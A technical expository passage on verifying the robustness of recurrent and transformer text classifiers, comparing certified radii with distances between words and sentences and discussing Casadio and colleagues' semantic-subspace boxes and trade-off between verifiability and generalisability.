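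A certificate can be useful even though the texts in its ball have zero volume. An image file can store only finitely many images, so these have zero volume too, but every point in a ball of radius 1/255 around a CIFAR-10 photograph is within half a grey level per colour value of a storable image. By contrast, the ball of radius 0.2 around "good" contains only one word, and its corner at (0.8, 0.4) is 0.2 away from the nearest word. The useful questions are how many texts the ball contains and how far its other points are from any text.

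### Verifiers for recurrent networks

The early verifiers for text networks drew their balls around word vectors. Several dealt with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and combine each word's vector with a hidden state carried over from the previous words. The LSTM, a common type, also has gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep. An LSTM therefore multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. CROWN's upper and lower lines cannot handle such a product because they bound a function of one variable.

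*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) encloses each product in the network between two planes found by gradient descent, then works backwards from the output as CROWN does. Its text experiments varied one word vector at a time, under the Euclidean norm, in LSTM classifiers that sort questions by the kind of answer required. Casadio and colleagues put the size of such networks at around 100,000 parameters.

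The main table of certified radii is for handwritten digits, which the network received in pieces that could all vary. For LSTMs with 32 hidden nodes, the average certified Euclidean radius fell from 0.232 with four pieces to 0.059 with fourteen. An attack found wrong answers at an average distance of 1.33 with four pieces and 0.91 with fourteen, so the certified radius fell from 17% to 7% of the attack distance. This is a bad sign for text, since many sentences have more than fourteen words.

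For the questions, Ko and colleagues mainly used the radii to compare words. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question that the network classified as asking for an entity, and "mountain" in one about a location. This use does not depend on whether a ball contains a second word, because the radius measures how sensitive the network is to each word's vector.

Two years later, *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues) replaced the planes' loose intervals with zonotopes. It centres the zonotope on an input vector and adds a noise term for each coordinate, which gives a ball in the maximum norm. Du and colleagues applied it to film reviews, toxic comments and malicious web addresses, again with networks of around 100,000 parameters, and ranked words by their individual radii. On one network for digit sequences, the average radius was 1.86 times POPQORN's. On another, the average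 running time fell from 46.78 minutes to 2.66.

### Verifiers for transformers

Transformers contain many more products because their attention layers multiply numbers computed from one word by numbers computed from another. Changing one word can affect the result at every position.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, bounded these products with a formula instead of a search. Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

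xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

The right-hand side is a plane that never rises above the product. In the same way, the inequality (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives a plane above the product.

Shi and colleagues trained small transformers, with one to three layers and around a million parameters, to classify Yelp reviews and film reviews from the SST dataset. They left out BERT because the methods of the time could not bound it tightly, and they removed part of a normalisation step from their own networks to make the bounds tighter.

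The experiments varied one or two word vectors. On the three-layer Yelp network, the average verified Euclidean radius was 0.072 when one word varied. Plain interval bounds gave 0.0000000007, about a hundred million times smaller. When two words varied, on shorter sentences, the radius was 0.035.

In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced DeepT, which extends zonotopes to balls defined by the Euclidean norm and by the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. The balls again surround word vectors, and the transformers have around a million parameters. Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art.

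The size of this advance depends on the comparison. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, credit DeepT with a gain in speed but write that it verifies no more than the backward method of Shi and colleagues. The two statements may refer to different versions of the older method, since Shi and colleagues described a slow version that works backwards through every layer and a faster one that works forwards through the attention layers.

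### Comparing radii with distances between words

A radius of 0.072 is hard to interpret unless we know how far apart the words are. Shi and colleagues provide some of this information by trying every word in the vocabulary at each position in a sentence and recording the distance to the closest one that changed the predicted label. The table gives their averages for one varied word under the Euclidean norm.

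| Reviews | Layers | Certified radius | Distance to the nearest label-changing word | Radius as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

These are averages over only ten sentences per network, but the pattern is clear. From one layer to three, the Yelp network's certified radius shrinks to about a seventh, while the nearest word that changes the label stays about as far away. The proofs cover less of the space around each word in the deeper networks, but single-word replacements do not seem to mislead those networks more easily. The table does not show how much of the shrinkage is due to looser bounds and how much to wrong answers at vectors that belong to no word.

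The certified radius also depends on the norm. For the three-layer Yelp network, it averages 0.284 in the ℓ₁ norm and 0.006 in the maximum norm. These radii cannot be compared directly, but they are only 2% and 3% of the corresponding distances to a label-changing word.

The table gives the distance to the nearest word that changes the label, which may not be the nearest word overall. A certified ball cannot contain a label-changing word, because the proof rules that out, but it could contain a harmless word such as a synonym. For the three-layer Yelp network, a typical synonym would have to be about fifteen times closer than the nearest label-changing word to fall inside the ball, and the table does not show whether any synonyms are that close.

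For texts in which only one word varies, Shi and colleagues ran the network on each candidate word to find the distance to the nearest one that changes the label. This distance is exactly the radius at which robustness to word substitutions fails, and it is larger than the certified radius, so the certified ball adds no information about actual texts in the single-word case.

A proof could be useful when several words vary at once, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and a sentence of 32, there are about 960,000 ways to replace one word but about 450 billion ways to replace two. However, the certified radii also get smaller when several words vary.

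Shi and colleagues, like Ko and colleagues, found the radii useful for ranking words by importance. SST has human ratings of sentiment for individual words, from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), with 2 as neutral. In a test on 100 sentences, the words with the smallest certified radii were on average 0.57 away from neutral, and those with the largest were 0.01 away. For the words that a simpler gradient-based method ranked most and least important, the averages were 0.47 and 0.40, so that method was much worse at identifying unimportant words.

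### Tighter bounds in 2026

Two recent verifiers improve on the plane that Shi and colleagues used. A second plane is just as valid, because (u_x − x)(u_y − y) cannot be negative either:

xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y

If x and y both lie between 1 and 3, the first plane is x + y − 1 and the second is 3x + 3y − 9. At (1, 1), the first plane gives the exact product, 1, while the second gives −3. At (3, 3), the second plane gives the exact product, 9, while the first gives 5. Their average error over the whole square is the same.

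Huang and colleagues point out that average error is the wrong target, because a proof succeeds or fails at the input where the margin is smallest, and the bound needs to be tight there. They therefore blend the two planes and adjust the proportions for each verification problem. (They also offer another family of planes, derived from curved bounds.) They report verifying 85% of the cases that existing methods could not.

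*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same blend differently. The better of two lower bounds p₁ and p₂ is their maximum, which equals p₁ + ReLU(p₂ − p₁). Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope s between 0 and 1 gives (1 − s)p₁ + s·p₂. Choosing s is then the same optimisation problem as choosing the slopes in α-CROWN.

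Liu and colleagues drew an ℓ₁ ball around a single word vector. They tested transformers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model with four. Their method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method did on six-layer networks, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. But the optimisation took 974 seconds on average to find one radius on the six-layer SST network, compared with 11 seconds for the older method.

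A certificate protects against synonym attacks only when the synonyms are inside the ball, and there may be none. Some papers also present certificates as protection, within the ball, against differences in how software splits a text into tokens, but a different tokenisation often changes the number of vectors, which puts the text outside the ball at any radius.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word may contain few practically meaningful words, which may limit the value of applying their method directly to language. They suggest keeping the verifier and changing the region, for example to a box around meaningful words. The bounds on attention do not require the region to be a ball. Bonaert and colleagues had already used a different region in 2021, when they used DeepT to certify transformers on long texts in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms.

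## The argument that a certifiable ball contains no other sentence

Suppose a verifier proves that a chatbot's classifier labels every vector in a ball around the vector for "are you a robot?" as "asking". The proof covers another question only if its vector lies in that ball. Casadio and colleagues (2022) argued that probably none do at the radii verifiers can handle. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) calls such a proof "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless" and says it gives no more assurance than measuring the network's accuracy.

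The argument has four steps:

1. Texts are isolated points in embedding space.
2. The nearest other relevant text to x₀ lies at some distance d.
3. Verifiers succeed only at radii smaller than d.
4. So the certified ball contains no relevant text except x₀, and the certificate guarantees only that the network labels x₀ correctly. Running the network once would show the same thing.

Step 1 is true but weak. A language model reads at most a fixed number of tokens, so there are finitely many possible texts, and finitely many distinct points always have gaps between them. The argument depends on how large these gaps are compared with the radii.

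The word "relevant" is needed because some texts share a vector. Casadio and colleagues note in *NLP Verification* that the sentence embedding in these experiments ignores letter case, so "Are you a robot?" and "are you a robot?" are the same point. Every ball around one contains the other, even at radius zero. A certificate is useful only for texts with different vectors, since this pair gives the classifier the same 384 numbers and needs no proof.

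### The 2022 experiment

Casadio and colleagues originally wanted to verify a region much larger than a ball, one that contained the questions about being a robot and nothing else. The tightest convex region around their 1,904 positive training questions would take far too long to compute in 384 dimensions, and faster approximations gave regions with almost no sentences in them. They settled on boxes, which need only the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.

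The plain box around the positive training questions contained 74% of the positive test questions and 7% of the negative ones. To exclude the negatives, they shrank the box or split the questions into clusters with a box each. They also rotated the data so that the boxes fitted more tightly. A rotated and shrunken box contained 39% of the positive test questions and none of the negative ones.

ERAN, a verifier that computes bounds layer by layer, was then run on 35 combinations of box, embedding model, network and training method. It could not verify a single box in the full 384 dimensions. This was surprising because even a linear classifier could fit more than 97% of the utterances. Training on 100,000 extra random points for each label didn't help.

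For comparison, they used ERAN to try to verify maximum-norm balls around the positive test questions. The largest radius it could verify was 0.001, compared with the 0.1 they cite for a network trained on pictures of clothing. They reported that the closest points in their text data were about 0.05 apart and concluded that a ball of radius 0.001 was unlikely to contain another valid sentence.

Their one success came after they reduced the vectors from 384 numbers to 30 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. ERAN then verified two small boxes, one containing six questions and the other three, but only for networks trained to be robust. The questions in each box were nearly identical, for example "who am i chatting with?", the same question without its question mark, and a version with "iwth" for "with". These regions are boxes fitted to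 the data, not balls, but they show that a verifier can verify a region containing several different texts.

### What the distance of 0.05 means

The 2022 paper defines its balls with the maximum norm but does not name the norm for the distance of 0.05. If it is also the maximum norm, the gap is 50 times the certified radius. If it is the Euclidean norm, the gap in the maximum norm could be smaller, but only up to a point. With n coordinates that each differ by at most m, the Euclidean distance is at most m√n. A Euclidean distance of 0.05 in 384 dimensions therefore requires some coordinate to differ by at least

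0.05 / √384 ≈ 0.0026

This is still more than twice the radius of 0.001, so the ball misses the neighbouring point under either norm.

Casadio and colleagues also describe the closest points as "within the distance of 0.05", which taken literally is an upper limit, but the argument requires a lower limit. They presumably mean that the closest points are about 0.05 apart, but they don't explain whether this is the distance between the single closest pair or a typical distance to the nearest neighbour.

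Even a precise figure would describe only this dataset, and people can type far more questions than it contains. Adding texts to the dataset never increases the distance from a text to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest of all possible texts is at most as far away as the nearest one in the dataset, and perhaps much closer.

It is therefore hard to prove that a ball around a sentence vector contains no other sentence. Finding one would refute the claim, but failing to find one does not prove it. Casadio and colleagues list as an open question whether it is possible to check that an arbitrary region contains meaningful sentences. Their conclusion is so far only about likelihood, which is weaker than the claim that the ball contains no other sentence.

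### Distances between tokens

When the inputs are token vectors, searching the embedding table can show whether a ball contains another sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT with 30,522 tokens. In the maximum norm, the closest two tokens are 0.030 apart. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, and the middle half of these distances lies between 0.093 and 0.119. The paper's proofs use radii of 0.001 to 0.002, at most 7% of the distance between the closest two tokens.

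Each of the 30,522 balls at those radii therefore contains exactly one token, so a region that varies every token vector in a text contains no other text. This is the clearest case of a vacuous certificate because the search covered the entire vocabulary.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges this. It considers attackers who change the vectors directly, not people who swap words, and says that the same kind of region is standard in earlier work on verifying transformers.

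*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) reports another full-vocabulary search, which found a smallest separation of 1.86 in a different language model. This is about sixty times the figure for BERT-tiny, but the two are not directly comparable. They may use different norms, and the scale of an embedding is arbitrary. Doubling every vector and halving the weights that first multiply them doubles all the distances without changing the network's answers. Only the ratio between the certified radius and the distance to the nearest text is informative.

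*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares its certified radius with the maximum-norm distances between words and their synonyms, antonyms and misspellings with a letter missing. In its toy classifier, the certified radius of 0.0001 is far below the average distance to a misspelling. According to the paper, the comparison gives only an order of magnitude, partly because the ball allows changes to every position at once, while a substitution changes one.

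*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It moved token vectors by an adversarial step of size 0.1 and found that the nearest token by angle was still the original one on all six tasks. But a single step reaches only one point of the ball, so the test could miss a token that lies in another direction.

Tokens also differ in how isolated they are. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested whether each token's neighbors look like samples from a smooth, fairly flat surface. The test often rejected this hypothesis in several open language models. A distance or density measured around one token may be a poor guide to another, and a single value of d for a whole vocabulary hides much of the variation between tokens.

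### Distances between whole prompts

Whether a ball around one prompt's hidden state contains another prompt's depends on the distance between them. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this distance is almost never zero. Their theorem covers decoder-only models, which read text from left to right, so it applies to Llama but not to BERT. It holds even for the vector at the last position alone.

The proof treats the squared distance between the last vectors of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore give the prompts different vectors with probability one, and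 gradient descent preserves this. Since there are finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length, with probability one they all have different vectors.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the model's output probabilities, under the same assumptions. A specification that required identical probabilities would therefore fail for practically every pair of texts. Robustness specifications avoid this by requiring only that the predicted class stay the same.

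The theorem gives no minimum distance, so Nikolaou and colleagues also measured distances. They compared all of the roughly five billion pairs among 100,000 prompts from sources that included Wikipedia and Python code. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the Euclidean norm after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the last layer. A ball of radius 0.2 around either prompt in the closest pair would therefore contain another sampled prompt at the middle layer, but not at the last.

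In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found that separations grow with depth because the vectors get longer. After rescaling, the separations stay roughly constant across layers, so the last layer is not a better place for a ball.

von Strauss also measured how far the last vector moves for each token that differs between two prompts. For the pairs that were hardest to separate, this distance shrank as prompts got longer. It makes sense that one changed token matters less among hundreds than among ten. A ball of fixed radius is therefore more likely to contain a second text if the original is long, and evidence from short questions may exaggerate how empty balls are in general. Rounding brings prompts together too. When von Strauss rounded the internal values to 4 bits, a few different prompts received exactly the same vector, though none did at 8 bits.

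### What volume does and does not show

In n dimensions, a maximum-norm ball of radius ε has volume (2ε)ⁿ. In the 30-dimensional space that Casadio and colleagues use in *NLP Verification*, this gives:

- for ε = 0.005, a volume of 0.01³⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰
- for ε = 0.05, a volume of 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

For ε = 0.001 in 384 dimensions, the ball's volume is 0.002³⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰³⁷. The 2022 paper gives 1.02 × 10⁻¹¹⁴⁹, which does not match its own radius. The error is enormous but does not affect the paper's comparison, because the paper's boxes have a volume of 6.62 × 10⁻³²⁰, far larger than the ball's under either figure.

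The balls seem so small by volume mostly because the space has so many dimensions. Shortening every side of a 384-dimensional cube by 1% removes 98% of its volume. The box volume of 6.62 × 10⁻³²⁰ gives an average side (geometric mean) of about 0.15, compared with 0.002 for the ball. So the boxes are about 74 times as wide as the ball, although their volume is 10⁷¹⁷ times as large. Volume also depends on the arbitrary scale of the embedding. Multiplying all vectors by 10 raises every volume in 30 dimensions by a factor of 10³⁰ without moving any text into or out of a ball.

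A ball with a small volume is not necessarily empty, because texts are not spread evenly through the space. In *NLP Verification*, the cubes with ε = 0.05 around the robot questions together fill about 5 × 10⁻²¹ percent of the box that encloses the training data. Yet they contain more than a third of the 144,500 new variants of these questions, because sentence embeddings place similar sentences close together. If the variants were spread evenly over the box, the expected number inside the cubes would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

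Even the cubes with ε = 0.005 contain about 2% of the new variants, and ERAN certified 89% of them. Some certified balls in this experiment may therefore contain other texts, so the claim that they never do is too strong.

### Typing errors

Variants with a single typing error are the most likely to fall inside a small ball. The two boxes that ERAN verified in 2022 contain such variants, so the objection that typing errors land very close to the original sentence is at least partly right.

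But a text has to be extremely similar to fall within the 2022 radius. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

The corners of the ball are its furthest points from the centre. For ε = 0.001 and 384 dimensions, they lie at a Euclidean distance of 0.001 × √384 ≈ 0.0196. If the sentence vectors have length 1, any text in the ball therefore has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the original.

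Many typing errors move a sentence far outside the certified ball. Casadio and colleagues made 14,450 variants of robot questions by inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating a character, as in "Are you a robt?". About 12% of the variants had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original. For vectors of length 1, that is a Euclidean distance of at least 0.89 and a maximum-norm distance of at least 0.046, which is 46 times the certified radius. The other 88% had a similarity above 0.6, but that threshold is far too low to show that they would be in the ball. With two larger embedding models, 98% of variants were above the threshold.

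A misspelling can change how software splits a word into tokens, so a one-letter error may replace one familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes inside GPT-2, an older language model. Random character changes and keyboard typos altered its internal vectors more than synonyms or shuffled words did. With 5% of characters mistyped, GPT-2's output differed from the original by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 when synonyms replaced 5% of words.

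That comparison exaggerates the difference. With a 5% chance of error per character, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing a typo, so the typos affected many more words than the synonyms did. The new tokens also changed the positions of later ones, and Chan and colleagues warn that their measure of internal change cannot separate this shift from a real change in representation. The experiment supports the view that typos are not reliably small changes for a language model, but it does not measure how far they move a sentence's embedding.

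### Stronger verifiers and robust training

The radius of 0.001 may reflect ERAN's loose bounds more than any property of text. In *ANTONIO*, Casadio and colleagues compare ERAN with Marabou, a complete verifier, on cubes with ε = 0.05. The table adds results from *NLP Verification* for a second dataset, in which the classifier recognises medical questions. "Robust training" here means training the network on points chosen within the cubes to cause errors.

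| Dataset | Training | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | ordinary | 0% | 1.8% |
| Robot questions | robust | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| Medical questions | ordinary | 5.0% | 38.0% |
| Medical questions | robust | 8.7% | 62.6% |

A better verifier and a better-trained network together raise the share of provable cubes from 5% to 63% on the medical questions. The third step of the argument therefore depended partly on the tools and networks of 2022. But on the robot questions, more than 80% of the cubes remain unproved. Marabou is complete, so each of these cubes contains a vector that the network mislabels, unless Marabou ran out of time on it.

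The radii in these experiments are not directly comparable with the 2022 radius of 0.001, because the later vectors have only 30 dimensions. A corner of the ε = 0.005 cube in 30 dimensions is 0.027 from the centre, not much further than the 0.020 for the original ball. Dropping dimensions also brings texts closer together, because a projection can shrink Euclidean distances but not increase them. So some of the progress since 2022 comes from moving the sentences closer together rather than from verifying larger regions.

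A linear classifier could help to separate the verifier's weakness from the network's. For a score w·x + b that is positive for "asking", the exact maximum-norm radius around x₀ is

(w·x₀ + b) / (|w₁| + … + |w_n|)

This follows from the formula for the minimum of a linear function over a ball and requires no verifier. Linear classifiers fit the robot data well, so comparing their radii with 0.001 would have been useful, but the 2022 paper does not include them.

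If a classifier is correct, no verifier or training method can certify a ball around x₀ that contains a text with a different label. As in the example of "good", "great" and "bad", the certified ball can therefore contain another text only if some text with the same label lies closer to x₀ than every text with a different label.

The misspelled versions of "who am i chatting with?" probably satisfy this condition. A thorough rewording of "are you a robot?" is less certain to, because the dataset deliberately includes negative examples such as "are you a doctor?".

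### Whether a vacuous certificate is worthless

A defender of ball verification might reply that a certificate still shows that the network behaves smoothly near the text. This reply has some merit, because Shi and colleagues identified unimportant words better with certified radii than with a simpler method, even though the balls may have contained no other words.

However, a network's smoothness around one text doesn't guarantee how it will behave on a text outside that region. A network can classify every point within 0.001 of a question as "asking" and points at a distance of 0.002 as "not asking", and a certificate for the 0.001 radius would still be correct. Two networks with the same certified radius can also behave quite differently at a distance of 0.05, where the nearest real sentence might be. A larger radius may be statistically associated with fewer errors on reworded sentences,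 but testing the network on reworded sentences would measure those errors more directly.

The certificate is more useful when the network can receive vectors that don't come from any text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* considers an attacker who has access to a model's internals and can feed it altered vectors. In a continuous language flow, the network itself moves vectors step by step towards the tokens of its output, so points between tokens are ordinary inputs. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* tests whether the model returns to a token after a small displacement. When the displacement was a sixteenth of the smallest distance between tokens, the average distance shrank to about 5% of its starting value, although some vectors first moved much further away.

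Rounding is a more ordinary source of such vectors. Storing a coordinate between −1 and 1 as a 16-bit floating-point number changes it by at most about 0.00025. A certificate with a radius of 0.001 therefore guarantees that a chatbot's classifier gives the same answer if the software stores the sentence vector this way to save memory.

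## Measuring the trade-off between provable regions and regions that contain sentences

Researchers can't list every sentence in a region of embedding space, but they can generate a large number of new sentences, embed them and count how many land in the regions they want to verify. Casadio and colleagues did this in *NLP Verification*. The journal version, which appeared online in April 2025, presents the main finding as a trade-off in which the regions that are easiest to verify contain the fewest new sentences.

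### Two measures

Suppose a study draws l regions S₁, …, S_l, and a network should give every point in region Sᵢ the label cᵢ. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier succeeds:

verifiability = (number of regions Sᵢ on which the verifier proves the label cᵢ) / l

Generalisability needs a test set T, which consists of the vectors of new sentences similar to the originals. It is the share of these vectors that lie in at least one region:

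generalisability = |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |T|

If a verifier succeeds on 80 of 100 regions, verifiability is 80%. If 30 of 1,000 new sentences fall inside the regions, generalisability is 3%. Generalisability depends only on the regions and the test set, so one can compute it without a network or a verifier.

For balls around fixed centres, some trade-off follows from the definitions. As ε grows, each ball keeps every sentence it already contained, so generalisability cannot fall. A specification that is true on the larger ball is also true on the smaller one, so the share of balls on which it is true cannot rise. Experiments can show how quickly each measure changes and whether regions of another shape do better on both, which the definitions do not rule out.

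### Datasets, network and test sentences

The study uses two datasets. The first is the set of robot questions, which has 3,400 positive sentences when the ambiguous utterances are again counted as positive. The second contains 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical queries from Reddit. A chatbot that must not give medical advice could use a classifier trained on these queries to recognise requests for it. Casadio and colleagues drew regions around 989 of the medical queries.

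Every region in the study surrounds positive sentences. The negative class is a mixture of everything else, so it has no common meaning that a region could represent.

A sentence embedding model turns each sentence into 384 numbers, which principal component analysis reduces to 30. The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden nodes and 2 outputs, for a total of about 4,200 parameters. With ordinary training, it correctly labels 93.57% of the robot test set and 94.49% of the medical test set. Casadio and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and report averages.

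They built the test set for generalisability by automatically altering the positive sentences. They introduced typing errors, deleted or repeated words, swapped neighbouring words, added negations and changed the tense or number of verbs. For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" becomes "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?" or "Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?". For the medical queries, they also added variations from Polyjuice, a sentence generator based on GPT-2. This produced 144,500 new robot questions, more than 40 for each original, and 11,209 new medical queries, about 11 for each original.

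### Balls of two sizes

The table gives the results for ordinary training and the verifier ERAN. It also includes one large box for each dataset, which Casadio and colleagues drew around all the positive sentences and then shrank until it contained no negative ones. For each negative sentence inside, they moved one face of the box just past it, choosing the face that would cut off the fewest positive sentences.

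| Dataset | Regions | Verifiability | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | 3,400 balls, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | 3,400 balls, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | one large box | 0% | 50.91% |
| Medical queries | 989 balls, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | 989 balls, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | one large box | 0% | 37.13% |

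On the medical queries, 0.09% is ten sentences. Unless some of the small balls overlap, at least 979 of the 989 contain none of the new queries, so nearly all of these certificates are vacuous as far as this test can detect. The 3,400 small balls around robot questions contain 2,821 new sentences, which is a higher rate but still less than one per ball on average.

The study has no results for radii between 0.005 and 0.05, and a radius of 0.01 or 0.02 might be a better compromise than either endpoint.

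Casadio and colleagues split the positive sentences into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a box around each one. ERAN verified few of these boxes, at most 1.33% for the robot questions and 4.08% for the medical queries.

### Boxes around rewordings

A ball allows the same amount of change in every direction. But rewording a sentence moves its vector further in some directions than in others, and a region can take its shape from examples of such movement. Casadio and colleagues call a region of this kind a semantic subspace. They construct it as follows:

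1. Take a sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and generate several rewordings. One for each kind of word-level change gives six.
2. Embed the original and the rewordings, which gives seven vectors.
3. Rotate the coordinate axes to line up with the directions in which the data vary most.
4. For each coordinate, find the lowest and highest value among the seven vectors. These 30 intervals form a box that contains all seven sentences.

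The rotation matters because a box fits badly around points that lie along a diagonal. The smallest box around (0, 0), (1.2, 0.8) and (2, 2) is a square of area 4. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the sides become 2√2 and 0.2√2, and the area falls to 0.8. Casadio and colleagues found the rotation with the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where the rows of X are sentence vectors. The rotated data are XV. They also rotated the data for the balls, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

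A tighter region would contain only the weighted averages of the seven vectors, but verifiers generally expect a box.

ANTONIO, a Python library, automates the whole process. It generates the rewordings, embeds and rotates them, draws the boxes and trains the networks. It then saves the networks and boxes in the file formats that competition verifiers read. Earlier methods for verifying text classifiers often built the choice of region into the verification algorithm. Casadio and colleagues separated the two, so users can change the embedding, the rewordings or the verifier without changing the rest.

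On the robot questions, boxes built from word-level changes capture 47.67% of the new sentences, compared with 38.47% for balls of radius 0.05. ERAN verifies 1.80% of the boxes and none of the balls. On the medical queries, boxes built from Polyjuice rewordings capture 28.74% of the new sentences, compared with 28.49% for the balls, a difference of only 28 sentences out of 11,209. But ERAN verifies 50.09% of these boxes, compared with 5.00% of the balls.

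Casadio and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to the shape of the boxes, because the word-level boxes and the balls have similar average volumes (1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³⁰). But volume changes so sharply with width in 30 dimensions that a few wide boxes can dominate the average while most boxes are much smaller than a ball. Some of the gain in verifiability may therefore come from most boxes being smaller. Size is less likely to explain why the boxes capture more robot questions, since smaller regions would normally capture fewer.

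### Training inside the regions

Casadio and colleagues then trained networks to give the correct answer throughout the regions. They used projected gradient descent, which searches a region for points where the network does badly. Starting from a sentence's vector x(0), each step is

x(t + 1) = proj_S[x(t) + γ · sign(∇L(x(t), y))]

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is when the correct label is y, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. The step moves every coordinate by γ in the direction that increases the loss. If the new point lies outside the region S, the projection proj_S moves it back to the nearest point inside. Training then adjusts the network to classify the resulting points correctly.

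The usual version of this method uses the same step size γ for every coordinate, which suits a ball. But a semantic subspace might be 0.2 wide in one direction and 0.01 in another, so a step of 0.02 would be small in the first and too large in the second. Casadio and colleagues therefore gave each coordinate its own step size.

The table compares the balls of radius 0.05 with the boxes. The boxes come from word-level changes for the robot questions and from Polyjuice for the medical queries. The verifier is Marabou, and the last column shows results for training inside boxes of the same kind.

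| Dataset | Regions | Ordinary training | Trained on balls | Trained on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | balls | 1.79% | 18.46% | 12.17% |
| Robot questions | boxes | 11.69% | 41.93% | 45.12% |
| Medical queries | balls | 37.96% | 62.57% | 57.45% |
| Medical queries | boxes | 61.57% | 66.22% | 82.24% |

Training on one kind of region always works best for verifying that kind. Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the rewordings is key to robust training. The results on the medical queries support this, since training on balls raises the share of verified boxes by less than 5 percentage points and training on boxes raises it by more than 20. The results on the robot questions support it much less, because training on balls achieves about nine tenths of the improvement there without using any rewordings.

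Training on the boxes lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The resulting networks correctly labelled 92.37% of the robot test set and 93.49% of the medical test set.

Adding the rewordings to the training data as ordinary examples did not have the same effect. On the robot questions, it raised test accuracy to 94.59%, the highest of any network in the study, but Marabou verified only 11.30% of the boxes, slightly fewer than with ordinary training. On the medical queries, adding Polyjuice rewordings lowered the verified share from 61.57% to 38.22%. This is probably because extra examples correct the network only at the vectors of those sentences, whereas a verifier checks all the vectors between them.

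Even when Casadio and colleagues trained networks inside the large cluster boxes, ERAN verified at most 0.41% of the boxes for the robot questions and 6% for the medical queries. Training raised verifiability for the small balls of radius 0.005 to 98.22% and 99.60%, respectively, but it could not add any sentences to those balls.

Because every region surrounds positive sentences, a network that labels all vectors "asking" would reach 100% verifiability on the robot questions. Measuring precision, the share of sentences labelled positive that really are positive, helps detect this problem. In a later experiment with more varied rewordings, robust training lowered precision on the robot test set from 95.68% to 84.97%, while the share of positive sentences the network found rose from 91.29% to 98.63%. On the medical queries, precision fell by only about two points. With vectors from a larger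 embedding model, precision on the robot questions dropped to 60.18%, compared with about 50% for a network that always answers "asking".

### How much depends on the verifier

ERAN's loose bounds caused many of its failures on the boxes, as they did on the balls. On the robot questions with ordinary training, Marabou verified 11.69% of the word-level boxes, over six times as many as ERAN. The choice of verifier can also change which kind of training looks better. On the medical boxes, ERAN verified 59.76% for the network trained on balls and 57.36% for the one trained on boxes, while Marabou verified more for the network trained on boxes.

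Casadio and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN and CORA, a verifier that computes with zonotopes, on the medical network trained inside the Polyjuice boxes.

| Verifier | Region around each query | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | box | 57.36% |
| CORA | zonotope | 55.73% |
| CORA | box | 29.10% |

Every row uses the same network and sentences, but the share of successful proofs ranges from 29% to 88% depending on the verifier. A verifiability figure therefore means little unless the report also names the verifier.

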